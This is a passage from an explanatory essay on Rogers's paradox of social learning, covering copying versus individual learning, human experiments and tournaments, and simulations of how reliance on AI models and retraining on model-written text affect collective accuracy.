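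Franz and Nunn's increase in average fitness is less of an escape from Rogers's paradox than it seems, because fitness multiplies from one generation to the next. Each generation, their model multiplies the learners' share of the population by the learners' fitness divided by the population's. If that share returns to its starting point, these ratios must multiply to one, so the population's compounded growth equals the learners'. For example, a population that grows by factors of 2 and 1.125 in alternate generations has an average factor of 1.56, but after two generations it is only as large as one that grows by 1.5 each time. In their model, only mutation can raise the population's compounded growth above the learners', by replenishing learners when they have almost disappeared. The ordinary average is the better measure for payoffs that add up, such as money or hours saved.

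The models differ in how answers meet the world again after somebody has copied them:

| Change to Rogers's model | Result compared with learners alone | What renews or sorts the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers recognise learners | Same average | Only the separate learners |
| Generations overlap | Same average | Only the separate learners |
| Skills can improve, but copiers only copy | Same average | Only the separate learners |
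| Copiers and their offspring stay local | Often a lower average, sometimes higher | Sometimes the greater reproduction of parents who are right |
| Right answers help adults survive | More people right | Deaths of people who are wrong |
| The mix of types adjusts quickly | Often a higher ordinary average | Extra learners after a change |
| Individuals find out first, then copy | Higher average | Everyone's own attempt |
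| Individuals copy, then test | Higher average if the test is cheap and the standard high | Each copier's test |
| Individuals copy, then always improve | Higher average | Each copier's further learning |

Under the first three changes, only a separate group of learners gets information directly from the world, and that group shrinks as copying spreads. The successful changes bring in information from the world during or after copying, so more copying doesn't simply mean older answers. In the most reliable of these, the copiers get that information themselves.

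### Whether a copier can recognise a failed answer

Rendell and colleagues assume that critical social learners, unlike Rogers's copiers, can tell that a behaviour is wrong without knowing which one is right. That is reasonable for a bow that won't shoot or a trap that catches nothing. It makes no sense in Rogers's own model, which has only two behaviours, because anyone who learns that one is wrong also knows that the other is right. A separate test for wrong behaviours is useful only if there are many possible behaviours and rejecting one is much easier than finding the right one.

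The test must also take little effort. Suppose everyone in the running example is a critical social learner, and testing takes effort worth a fraction c_v of the value of a right answer. One person who stopped testing would save c_v but would be left with a stale answer one time in twenty, each time losing the 0.7 that finding out would have yielded. So testing benefits the individual only if c_v is less than 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.035. Above that, people who copy without testing begin to spread, even though a population in which everyone tested could still do far better than one made up only of learners.

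For example, if testing reduces a learner's payoff by 0.1, the population settles at about 32% critical social learners and 68% plain copiers. About 90% of people are right, and the average payoff is 0.86. Free riding returns, but it removes only part of the gain. If testing reduces the payoff by 0.21 or more, critical social learners disappear and Rogers's mix returns, with its average payoff of 0.70.

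Franz and Nunn found a similar pattern in simulations that set the cost of testing at 0.1. Critical social learners became common only when both the rate of change and the cost of finding out for oneself were intermediate. Plain copiers did better in a stable environment, where copies were seldom wrong and the test was rarely needed. In a very changeable environment, copies were wrong so often that learners did better by not copying at all. Franz and Nunn therefore doubt that such rules are as widespread among animals as some researchers have assumed, though they make an exception for modern humans because our culture accumulates improvements.

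Their critical social learners never made a mistake when testing, but real tests sometimes miss wrong answers. Occasional mistakes matter less than one might expect, because a wrong answer that gets past one generation is tested again in the next. If testing were free in the running example but each test missed a wrong answer half the time, about 95% of people would still be right. If tests missed nine wrong answers in ten, only 69% would be right, and the average payoff would fall slightly below the learners' 0.70.

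These figures assume that each new test has a chance of catching a mistake that earlier tests missed. If the shellfish cause harm only after thirty years, tasting a little will not reveal it, however many generations repeat the test. Reliable testing therefore requires an independent check, one whose errors do not come from the same source as the answer. Asking a cousin whether the bay is safe is easy, but it is not an independent check if the cousin learned from the same grandfather.

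## What experiments with people show about copying and finding out

People don't have to follow the fixed rules in these models, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether real groups suffer the loss that Rogers predicted. Kameda and Nakanishi tested this by having students play a game in which the right answer kept changing, and comparing players who could see each other's choices with players who couldn't.

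### Where is the rabbit?

The players were 300 undergraduates at Hokkaido University in Japan. In each of 60 rounds, a rabbit was in one of two nests, and anyone who guessed the right nest earned 30 yen. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds and stayed where it was in the rest. The game never revealed where the rabbit had been. Players saw only their total earnings, once every five rounds.

A "rabbit-search-machine" gave hints, and a player who relied only on it would be right about 67% of the time. Each search cost 162 of the players 15 yen, half the prize. The others got the hints for free. Independently of this, 216 players were in groups of six and saw, for free, what three of the other five had guessed in the previous round. The remaining 84 played alone.

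A group member might skip the search to save 15 yen. Suppose the three people he observed had all searched in the previous round and followed their hints. The majority of them would have been right about 74% of the time. Because the rabbit may have moved since, copying their answer now would be right about 65% of the time, almost as often as a new search. But if those three reason the same way and stop searching, their guesses become much less useful.

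| Condition | Players | Correct rounds (of 60) | Earnings (yen) | Paid searches per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid search, in groups | 120 | 36.4 | 877.5 | about 14 |
| Paid search, alone | 42 | 37.2 | 841.4 | about 18 |
| Free search, in groups | 96 | 42.1 | 1,263.8 | none |
| Free search, alone | 42 | 40.4 | 1,210.7 | none |

Each correct round earned 30 yen and each search cost 15 yen, so the number of paid searches follows from the other figures. In an average round, about 24% of group members paid to search, compared with 31% of people playing alone. The other 76% relied on others' guesses or their own earlier ones. The gap between groups and solo players widened as the game went on, while the groups became more alike in how much they searched. Within a group, the pattern was closer to some members searching and others free riding than to everyone searching now and then.

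Players in groups earned about 4% more than solo players, whether or not searching was free. The difference was statistically significant when Kameda and Nakanishi pooled the two prices (F(1,296) = 4.37, p < 0.05), but the chance to copy accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in earnings that remained after allowing for price. The test counted every player as a separate observation, although members of a group influenced one another, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value indicates.

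Copying did not make the players who paid for searches more accurate. Group members got 0.8 fewer rounds right, which cost them 24 yen, but they saved 60 yen on searches. In Rogers's model the saving and the loss cancel exactly, but here the saving was larger.

Group members may have done better largely because they bought fewer searches that weren't worth the price, rather than because they copied cleverly. For the solo players, each search brought in about 12 yen and cost 15. Someone who never searched and guessed at random could expect to get 30 rounds right and earn 900 yen, more than either set of paying players averaged. In Rogers's model, by contrast, learners always do better than guessers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people search less when they can watch others, but only weak evidence that copying raises average earnings where finding out is worthwhile.

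### Learners who also look at others

Kameda and Nakanishi offer a different explanation, which is that people are more flexible than the learners in Rogers's model. A person who searches and gets only a weak hint can copy others instead, so copying helps learners as well as free riders.

They examined this idea in a simulation where inherited traits controlled whether an individual gave something up to search, how clear a hint had to be before the individual acted on it, and how strongly the individual favoured the majority among three members of the previous generation. Individuals could vary only how they used the information they had, and could not switch between searching and free riding.

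Kameda and Nakanishi simulated populations with and without copying. When hints were right 66% of the time and the environment changed once in a hundred generations, a search cost of 5.4% of the benefit was enough to reduce searchers to less than 5% of the population that could copy. With the same search cost, everyone searched in the population that could not copy. The population with copying still had higher average fitness, as it did at every combination of search cost and rate of change in the simulations.

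The advantage was greatest when searching was moderately accurate and disappeared when it was perfectly accurate, because searchers then had nothing to learn from others. So this kind of flexibility would achieve nothing in the running example, where finding out always succeeds. Critical social learners would still gain, because they copy before making the effort to find out, whereas the searchers in the simulation make that effort first.

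There is good evidence that people use others' choices in this selective way. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 people guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. In two conditions, with 234 people in total, group members saw every ball that anyone in their group had drawn. In one of these, they also saw each other's guesses, which added no information about the urn. The people who saw the guesses were still right more often, apparently because others had done some of the counting for them, and they relied on others almost only when the draws were nearly balanced between the colours.

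Draws in that experiment were free, so nobody could avoid a cost by leaving the drawing to others, and the urn stayed the same throughout a game, so no answer could go out of date. Even under such easy conditions, copying does not always help. Agranov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, in which four people at a time made their choices after seeing those of earlier participants. These people misread the earlier choices so badly that they would have done much better by ignoring them.

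### A tournament for copying strategies

The rabbit game had only two possible answers. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) studied how best to copy when there are many possible answers. They offered €10,000 for the best computer program and received 104 entries. The competitors were simulated, but people, mostly academics from a wide range of fields, had designed them.

Each program controlled individuals in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and any payoff could change from one round to the next. An individual made one of three moves in each round:

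- Innovate taught it a random new behaviour and that behaviour's exact payoff.
- Observe showed it what somebody else was doing, with some risk of error.
- Exploit meant using a behaviour it already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

An individual earned nothing in a round it spent innovating or observing. In each round, every individual had a 1-in-50 chance of dying. Individuals with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacement, which usually ran the same program as its parent. A program's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. Programs first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together.

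Scores in the paired contests ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. Other things being equal, a program that learned only by observing scored 0.43 higher than one that learned only by innovating. Programs also did better if they spent little time on either kind of learning and learned mainly when payoffs had just dropped. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. When Rendell and colleagues altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

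This success is surprising because copying used up a move, just as innovating did, and often taught the observer nothing new. In the paired contests, 53% of Observe moves failed in this way, usually because the observer already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying worked because individuals use the best behaviour they know, so observers see behaviours that have already been selected. An innovator gets a random behaviour. In the distribution used for the tournament, if a random behaviour is worth 1 on average, the better of two is worth 1.5 on average and the best of five about 2.3. When Rendell and colleagues removed this selection from the simulation, copying performed poorly.

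The winner also took account of the age of its information. If a behaviour paid w when last seen, i rounds ago, and behaviours pay m on average, it estimated the present payoff as

w(1 - u)^i + m(1 - (1 - u)^i),

where u is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in a round. With u at 0.05, a behaviour that paid 10 ten rounds ago, in a world where the average is 2, has an expected payoff of about 6.8. Rogers's copiers would go on treating it as worth 10.

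The tournament does not refute Rogers. It rewarded programs for spreading, and the programs that spread best tended to give their populations the lowest average payoff when they were the only program present. Rendell and colleagues conclude that pure copiers can invade a population that mixes copying with innovation, and may leave it worse off. Populations made up only of copiers maintained high payoffs only when copying errors introduced new behaviours. As one would expect of a successful free rider, discountmachine won even without such errors when other programs were there to innovate.

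Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) ran a second tournament, reported in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, with 51 entries and €25,000 in prize money. This time, individuals could also spend a round improving a behaviour they knew. Improved behaviours brought greater rewards, and anyone who copied one got all the improvements, which made copiers stronger rivals than in Ehn and Laland's model. Programs that copied more again did better, while improving behaviours was not generally worthwhile. Simple copying did especially well once others had made many improvements.

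### Programming contests

People have also mixed copying and innovation on problems much harder than finding a rabbit. From 1998 to 2012, the software company MathWorks ran week-long online contests in which participants wrote code for problems similar to finding the shortest route through many cities. Such problems leave room for continual improvement. The website automatically scored each entry and published it with its score and author, so anybody could copy and alter the best code so far.

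Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, analysed 45,793 valid entries by 1,964 participants in 19 online programming contests. They measured copying by the share of lines an entry shared with the leading entry at the time. Copying was very common. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, an earlier analysis of the same contests, found that at least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries.

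Participants ranged from "incurable mavericks", who never submitted anything much like the leading entry, to "extreme conservatives", who only made small changes to it. People at either extreme rarely took the lead. Those most likely to take it were in between, sometimes copying closely and sometimes trying something quite different. Miu and colleagues measured similarity to the leading entry on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that each extra 0.1 in a participant's average similarity raised the odds of ever taking the lead by about 42%, and each extra 0.1 in the range of a participant's similarity scores raised them by about 48%.

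The second estimate may exaggerate the value of flexibility. Participants who took the lead submitted ten times as many entries on average as those who never did, and the statistical model did not adjust for this. Each extra entry gives a participant another chance to lead and can widen their range, which is zero after a single entry. Persistence alone could therefore produce part of the association. It is harder to explain the poor results of people who refused to copy by a lack of persistence, since many of them could have improved their scores just by starting from the leader's code.

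The contests also suggest a reason why people find things out even when others will copy the result. The prizes were trivial, such as a T-shirt, but participants valued taking the lead. Participants who had taken the lead were copied more afterwards, even on entries that did not lead and after allowing for the entries' scores. *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) argues that people gain from being listened to, a reward that Rogers's learners don't get, and that this can sustain some individual learning where copying would give better answers.

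### How much people copy when they can choose

Many people copy much less than the theory predicts for calculating free riders, who would copy until it no longer benefited them. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several independent research groups have found that people copy less than would be best for them. In an online quiz of 100 questions described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 68 of 225 participants never copied anyone, and only 19 copied on more than half the questions. But when participants could see how successful others were or how often others had been copied, those who copied more scored higher.

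This reluctance lowers the individual's payoff but could benefit the group. In the running example, stopping the spread of copying at 75% instead of 88% would raise the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.79. But the paper on China and the West found that the amount of copying differs between cultures, so we can't assume the same reluctance everywhere.

Other people can make a person explore less or more. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews experiments in which people explored less in groups than alone, while the groups' performance improved. In another experiment, people who watched highly exploratory partners explored more themselves. When participants could choose whom to learn from, however, they preferred partners who explored less, perhaps because consistent behaviour looks competent. *Collective incentives reduce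 over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups* (Deffner, Mezey and colleagues, 2024) reports that people were less prone to rely too much on others when rewards depended on the group.

The experiments support Rogers's account of the temptation to free ride better than his prediction of its effect on the group. Some people search while others free ride, but the resulting loss can shrink or vanish when those who search also learn from others. However, the conditions were favourable. Players of the rabbit game could earn at most 1,800 yen, so mistakes cost them little. Group members saw a table of everyone's earnings every five rounds, and programmers saw the score of any code before they copied it. Someone who copies a neighbour's diet or investments may wait years for comparable evidence, and may never see how the neighbour fared.

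A player who searches also benefits more in a small group. In a group of six, his search influences the guesses he will see in later rounds. In a large population, almost all of the benefit goes to strangers, so players are more tempted to leave the search to someone else.

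## What happens when everyone can copy an AI model

Players in the rabbit game saw three other people's guesses, whereas someone who asks a language model indirectly copies everyone whose writing it was trained on. Collins and colleagues (preprint 2025; *Philosophical Transactions A*, 2026) simulated adding a source of this kind to a population much like Rogers's. On average, people ended up knowing no more than they would have without it.

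### An AI that matches the average person

Each simulated population has 1,000 people. At any moment one behaviour is right for the world, and at each step there is a 1% chance that it changes, which makes everybody wrong until they learn the new one. A person can try to find out the right behaviour, copy someone at random, or ask the AI. Trying to find out succeeds 66% of the time, but a penalty of 0.05 lowers the effective success rate to 62.7%. Copying and asking carry no penalty. People who are right have a 93% chance of surviving each step, and people who are wrong have an 85% chance. Newcomers replace the dead and usually learn in the same way as the survivor they descend from.

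At the end of each step, the AI takes on the population's average. If 60% of people are right, the AI's answers will be right 60% of the time in the next step.

Collins and colleagues measure a population's understanding by the share of people who are right after each step's deaths. Without any copying, this share is 0.627 × 0.93, or 0.58. It was still 0.58 when people could ask the AI, even when copying other people became more demanding or less reliable, which made the AI less demanding or more reliable by comparison.

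Replacing the elder with an AI makes no difference because the AI adds no information. In a population where 60% of people are right, copying a random person works 60% of the time, and so does asking an AI that matches the average. This AI doesn't take a vote or weigh evidence, so it is right no more often than the people it learns from. Calling it "more reliable" than a person only means that copying from it introduces fewer errors. Rogers's equations therefore still apply to the running example, and copying would again spread until about 12% of people found things out for themselves.

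However, the simulation is a weaker test of the paradox than Rogers's algebra, in which copying starts with a clear advantage and then loses it. Collins and colleagues set the AI's success rate equal to their measure of understanding, so an AI that learned from a population of learners would be right 58% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a learner. By these formulas, even the first person to ask the AI would do worse than by learning independently. Some people may ask it only because each newcomer has a small chance of learning differently from its parent.

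### Blocking the AI or overriding its answers

Collins and colleagues compared two safeguards. One makes the AI unavailable whenever it is expected to succeed less often than people who find out for themselves. An interface could do this by withholding answers on subjects where the AI has a poor record. The other lets people ask the AI first and, if its answer fails, try to find out for themselves, as Enquist's critical social learners do.

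Blocking greatly reduced people's reliance on the AI but left average understanding unchanged. Overriding raised average understanding at all three rates of change that Collins and colleagues tried (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5), but helped less when the world changed very fast.

A block is a choice between two methods based on their average record. If the AI and finding out each work 63% of the time, people will be right 63% of the time whichever one they use. With overriding, people judge each answer separately and use the second method only where the first has failed. Both methods fail only about 14% of the time, so 86% of people end up right, and the AI then learns from them. If finding out works 62.7% of the time, the formula for critical social learners in Section 3 gives a long-run average, before deaths, of 99% right when u is 0.01, 94% when it is 0.1 and 77% when it is 0.5. When u is 0.5, half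 of all answers expire at each step, so people must find out many more answers for themselves.

The block also comes too late to protect the AI's accuracy. It lets everyone ask the AI as long as asking works better than finding out for oneself, and the AI's answers get worse when everyone asks. The block takes effect only once asking is no better than that, when copiers in Rogers's model would stop spreading anyway.

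A stricter block could help. In the running example, a rule that kept 40% of people away from the AI would hold the average payoff at its peak of 0.81. But it would deny those people a source that was better for them than finding out for themselves.

Overriding needs no such rule, but it does need people who can recognise a wrong answer. In the simulation, everyone can tell correctly and without effort whether an answer worked. As with any critical social learner, the gain would shrink if testing took effort or missed mistakes. Collins and colleagues point to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that users be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" an AI system's output, but this power is useful only to people who can tell which answers to override.

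### How often to update the AI

An AI can also be out of date because nobody has retrained it. Collins and colleagues varied the probability that the AI updates at each step, in a population where everyone overrides wrong answers. Rare updates reduced understanding, more so when the world changed faster. Beyond a certain point, more frequent updates made little difference.

Suppose the AI updates with a probability of 0.1 at each step instead of every time. The chance that an answer which was right at the last update is still right then falls only from 99% to 91% if u is 0.01, but from 90% to 47% if u is 0.1.

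Faster updating would do less for people who never test the answers. In the running example, more frequent model releases mean a smaller u. At Rogers's equilibrium, a smaller u means that fewer people find things out for themselves and copiers are no more accurate than before.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an AI can update too fast. In their model, people try to estimate a fixed number. Each person gets one noisy clue at the start and no further evidence. At every step, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the AI's output and the estimates of those they listen to. The AI's output a changes according to

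a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 - ρ) m(t),

where m(t) is a weighted average of people's current estimates. A small ρ means fast updating. Everyone eventually agrees, and the model's measure of success is how close that agreement comes to the plain average of the original clues.

Even without an AI, people can settle on a belief that differs from that average if they listen mostly to their own group. Suppose that a majority is twice as large as a minority, and that two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they are in the same group. The majority holds two thirds of the clues but ends up with 78% of the influence on what everyone believes. A developer could try to correct this by giving the minority more weight in the AI's training data, but the right weights depend on how divided the society is and how much each group relies on the AI. The developer won't know either exactly.

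Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for training weights that improve on having no AI across a range of such conditions. They proved that a range of weights works if the AI updates more slowly than a certain speed. Above that speed essentially none do, because the AI keeps retraining on estimates that already contain the majority's excess influence and its own earlier output. The slowest AI does well because, as ρ approaches 1, their formula for the final agreement reduces to the AI's first average, which it took before people had influenced one another.

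So the two models differ on the value of old information. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the truth never changes and nobody discovers anything after the start, so the oldest data are the least contaminated. In the model by Collins and colleagues, the oldest data are the most likely to be wrong, because the truth changes and people keep discovering things. Retraining should help when people have discovered something since the last update, and do harm when they have mostly repeated what the AI told them. Questions about prices and Roman history would therefore need different retraining schedules, although a general-purpose model answers both.

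### Sending each person to a suitable source

Such a model also mixes the beliefs of people who know a subject with those of people who don't. Acemoglu and colleagues compared it with separate AIs for separate topics, each trained on the group with first-hand information about its topic. With these specialised AIs, beliefs on every topic were closer to the truth than with no AI. Replacing them with a single general AI made beliefs about at least one topic less accurate, because one set of training weights cannot favour a different group for each topic.

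The comparison with having no AI favours the specialists, though, because people in the model who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero, and the social averaging counts that zero like any other opinion. A source that leaves these people out therefore starts with an advantage.

In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) let a program choose how each person learned. They extended the simulations of Collins and colleagues to include three AIs. One learned from the people who had copied in the previous step, one from those who had found out for themselves, and one from everybody. People also differed in how good they were at finding things out. When people chose their sources at random, the population's understanding settled at 0.578. When the program chose for them, based on the expected performance of every person and AI, understanding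 reached 0.926, even though people could copy only their ten nearest neighbours and one of the AIs was always unavailable. The maximum is about 0.93, because even people who are right have a 7% chance of dying at each step.

The program and the block both use expected performance, but the block has only two averages. The program can pick out a particular neighbour who is doing well, and somebody who is known to be right is a much better source than a population in which 63% are right. Keeping an up-to-date record of how well a thousand people and three AIs are doing amounts to testing them continually. The program in effect does the checking that critical social learners do for themselves, and the simulation imposes no penalty for it.

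Bhatt and colleagues also studied how real people choose between sources. They recruited 80 participants to answer multiple-choice maths questions. By giving up points, participants could hand a question over to a language model or to a human helper of average ability, but they could not then change the answer. In a pilot, people with no help got about 60% right. Participants who could choose freely between the helpers got 58%, and those who also received suggestions about whom to use got about 61%. Participants did best, at 65%, when they were forced to hand over their next question of the same level after making a mistake.

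These differences are small for a study of this size, and the language model, Llama-3-70B, was an older one that got only 44% of the high-school questions right. Still, the results suggest that people can't be relied on to find the best source themselves. The forced version also depended on somebody knowing the right answers, since the system had to detect a mistake before acting on it.

### Language models in a world of changing facts

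In all these simulations, the AI absorbs people's beliefs directly. Real language models learn from text, including text that earlier models wrote, and learning from earlier models' text loses information even when the world doesn't change. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new generation on text the previous one had produced. After twelve generations, four fifths of the rare words had disappeared from the training text, because each new batch missed some by chance. When 30% of each batch was fresh text from the book, about three quarters of the rare words remained.

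To study outdated answers as well, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text gave each person's city in sentences such as "X took the train back to Y". It mentioned the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times each and the 1,000 least prominent about once each. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u.

The model was OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Each generation trained on a mix of fresh text, which gave everyone's current city, and text written by the previous generation. In some lineages every generation started from the original pretrained weights, while in others each generation started from the previous one's weights. Le then asked the models where each person lived, and counted an answer as stale if it named a city where that person used to live.

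The table shows the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of stale ones, averaged over generations 6 to 10 and three repetitions:

| Rate of change, u | Restart, 10% fresh | Restart, 30% fresh | Restart, 50% fresh | Continue, 10% fresh | Continue, 30% fresh | Continue, 50% fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 36 / 0 | 65 / 0 | 81 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 / 2 | 20 / 2 | 31 / 1 | 29 / 5 | 55 / 5 | 74 / 4 |
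| 0.1 | 8 / 4 | 18 / 3 | 29 / 2 | 24 / 9 | 50 / 8 | 68 / 7 |
| 0.2 | 6 / 6 | 15 / 5 | 27 / 4 | 16 / 15 | 40 / 14 | 59 / 12 |
| 0.4 | 4 / 10 | 12 / 8 | 23 / 7 | 9 / 20 | 28 / 21 | 46 / 19 |

Restarting models that trained only on fresh text were right about 53% of the time, however fast the facts changed. Mixing in copied text lowered accuracy considerably, to about 20% for restarting lineages with 30% fresh text at the running example's rate of change of 0.05. Nearly all of that drop came from knowledge lost in copying rather than from staleness, since these lineages did no better when no facts changed.

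The lineages that continued from earlier weights contained more facts, so their accuracy could fall further as the world changed. With 30% fresh text, it fell from 65% in an unchanging world to 55% at a rate of change of 0.05 and 28% at a rate of 0.4, where 21% of their answers were stale. More fresh text made them much more accurate but hardly reduced the share of stale answers. Even with half the text fresh, 19% of answers at the highest rate named a former city.

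Le compares inherited weights to an individual's memory. Each generation adds what it learns to what it inherited, so when nothing changed, continuing lineages with enough fresh text outperformed even models trained only on fresh text. But this memory also preserves addresses that are no longer correct. When Le used real research abstracts written after OPT-125m's original training, continuing lineages also became worse than restarting ones at predicting rare words.

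The abstracts also show that new text doesn't necessarily make old text false. Le replaced all the source abstracts with later ones in each generation, so by the tenth generation the lineage was learning from papers written more than three years after the first ones. This did little additional harm to the models' predictions. Newer papers use some new words, but the old words don't become wrong the way an old address does when someone moves. Rogers's problem should therefore be most serious for facts that go out of date, such as prices, laws and the current version of a program.

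Le could predict part of the decline with one equation. If q is the share of facts that one generation knows, the share that the next one knows is

φ + (1 - φ) σ (1 - u) q,

where φ is the share that the fresh text supplies by itself and σ is the chance that copying preserves a fact. For example, if fresh text supplies 20% of the facts and copying preserves 80% of the others, a lineage settles at about 56% accuracy when nothing changes and 41% when u is 0.2.

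For the restarting lineages, Le estimated φ and σ with u at zero and then used them to predict accuracy at every other rate of change. The predictions were off by about 0.02 on average for people whom the text mentioned a few times, and by about 0.01 for those it mentioned about once. The equation failed for the most prominent people. Models hardly forgot them in the unchanging world, so Le could not estimate φ and σ separately, and some predictions were off by as much as 0.7. The equation also described the continuing lineages poorly.

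Le calls the result Rogers's paradox at the level of the model, but the experiment covers only half of the paradox. It shows that a model trained on copied text gives outdated answers, at least when the model is small and each person has only one fact to remember. It doesn't include people choosing between finding something out themselves and asking the AI. Le fixed the share of fresh text at 10%, 30% or 50%, but outside the experiment it depends on how many people still find things out and write them down. Le analyzes people's choice in a separate mathematical model, in which the AI's accuracy settles at 1 - c, as it did for Rogers's copiers.

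## How many people must keep finding out for themselves

In Le's model of people's choices, learners find answers for themselves and are always right, at a cost of c, while askers get answers from the AI almost for free. Everybody writes down the answers they have, and the next AI trains on that text. Askers only repeat what the current AI already contains, so all the new information comes from learners. From these assumptions we can work out how accurate the AI will be for any share of learners, and then how many people will choose to learn.

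### How many learners a given accuracy requires

Call the share of training text that comes from learners the fresh share, f. If people write all the text, f equals the share of learners, h. A statement in the training text is right if a learner wrote it, or if an asker repeated a right answer. By the time people use the new model, a fraction u of the facts has changed. Its accuracy is therefore

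a(t + 1) = (1 - u)[f + (1 - f) a(t)].

If f stays the same, accuracy settles at

a = (1 - u)f / (u + (1 - u)f).

This equals the payoff of Rogers's copiers when a share f of the population learns.

Solving for f gives the fresh share that any level of accuracy requires:

f = ua / ((1 - u)(1 - a)).

In the running example, where u is 0.05, the AI would be 80% accurate if 21% of people were learners and 90% accurate if 47% were. It would reach 95% only if everyone were a learner, and it could never do better than that, because one fact in twenty changes between training and use. In a subject where u is 0.01, 9% learners would be enough for 90% accuracy and 19% for 95%.

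Some training text, such as automatically generated web pages, comes directly from earlier models. If this text makes up a share s of the total, f is only (1 - s)h, so we must divide every required share of learners by 1 - s. If s is 0.3, for example, 68% of people must be learners to reach 90% accuracy, instead of 47%.

### How many people will choose to learn

An asker's payoff is a, the AI's accuracy, and a learner's is 1 - c. As learners switch to asking, less fresh text reaches the next model and its accuracy falls. As in Rogers's model, switching stops when the two payoffs are equal:

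a = 1 - c.

Putting this accuracy into the formula for the fresh share gives

f = u(1 - c) / (c(1 - u)),

which is the same as Rogers's equilibrium share of learners. The share of people who learn is then h = f / (1 - s).

In the running example, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%. At that point 12% of people are learners if people write all the training text, and 18% if models write 30% of it. Learners and askers both have a payoff of 0.70, so the mean payoff is the same as if the AI didn't exist.

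In this model, the AI's accuracy in the long run depends only on how much effort it takes people to find out for themselves, so better technology doesn't improve it. More model-written text doesn't change the accuracy or the mean payoff either, but it raises the share of people who find out for themselves, from 25% when s is 0.5 to 61% when s is 0.8. Once s passes about 0.88, the AI would be less than 70% accurate even if everyone found out for themselves, so nobody has a reason to ask it.

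Le checked the algebra by simulating 4,000 people and 4,000 facts. The mean payoff rose after the AI arrived, while most people were still learning, and fell back to 0.70 as more began to ask the AI. Each person wrote about one fact chosen at random, so in any period nobody wrote about 37% of the facts, and the AI kept its old answers to those. To make up for these gaps, the share of learners had to be about 1.6 times as large, or 28% when s is 0.3. Real coverage is surely more uneven, since people write far more about some facts than others.

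The simulated people follow the model's own rules, so the simulation's agreement with the algebra is not evidence about real users. Le's preprint reports no test of this equilibrium with real users or trained language models.

### Imperfect copying, unequal costs and majority answers

The formulas so far assume that copied text preserves every right answer. If the AI keeps a copied fact only with probability σ, the fresh share at equilibrium becomes

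f = (1 - c)(1 - (1 - u)σ) / ((1 - u)(1 - (1 - c)σ)).

With σ at 0.9, the running example needs 29% fresh text, compared with 12% when copying is perfect. Even if facts never changed, it would need 19%, because learners would have to rediscover facts lost in copying. The AI is 70% accurate in all these cases, so perfecting copying would reduce the number of learners without improving the AI's answers.

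Unequal costs change the result more. A botanist can identify a mushroom with much less effort than a beginner, so the botanist has less reason to ask the AI. Le spreads costs evenly from 0 to 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.3, and sets s at 0.3. The AI's accuracy then settles at 0.81 and the mean payoff at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. The learners are the people whose cost is below 0.19, about 32% of the population. They do as well as they would without the AI, and everyone else does better. Somebody with a cost of 0.6, for example, would have a payoff of 0.40 alone but gets 0.81 by asking.

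The strict form of Rogers's paradox, in which nobody is better off, depends on learning taking everyone the same effort. Real people differ a great deal in what they can easily find out, so a version with unequal effort is more realistic. In that version, the AI's accuracy depends on how much effort learning takes for the person who is just undecided between learning and asking. More model-written text does make the AI less accurate, because it takes more learners to offset it, and each additional learner needs more effort than the last. Accuracy falls from 0.84 when s is 0 to 0.76 when s is 0.6.

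Le's basic model also assumes that the AI gives each version of a fact as often as that version appears in the training text. If a quarter of the text gives a product's new price, the AI gives the new price a quarter of the time. Le also simulated an AI that always gives the majority version, with nine statements of each fact in the training text. Accuracy and mean payoff still settled at 0.70, but the fresh share at that point rose from 0.12 to 0.32.

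The share rises because a correction now needs a majority within a single batch of text. After a fact changes, the AI keeps giving the old answer, and the askers repeat it, until learners happen to write at least five of the nine statements of that fact in a batch. With 12% fresh text, this happens less than once in 400 model releases, and with 32%, about once in eight. If the text contained many more statements of each fact, the fresh share would have to be close to one half. A developer could lower the required share by giving recent text more weight, which Le's simulated AI doesn't do.

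### The share that would be best for everyone

At the equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, but other people would gain if somebody did. Suppose one asker among the 1,000 people in the running example becomes a learner. His payoff stays at about 0.70, but once the training text has adjusted, the remaining 880 or so askers together get about one and a half more right answers each period. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal of economic work on AI and learning, argues more generally that society gains more from a person's effort to learn than that person does. People therefore put too little effort into learning even before they have an AI to ask.

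Le doesn't calculate how many learners would be best, but the accuracy formula is enough to work it out. Start with the case where people write all the text. If everyone were right without any effort, the mean payoff would be 1. Two things reduce it, the effort of the learners and the wrong answers of the askers:

mean payoff = 1 - ch - (1 - h)u / (u + (1 - u)h).

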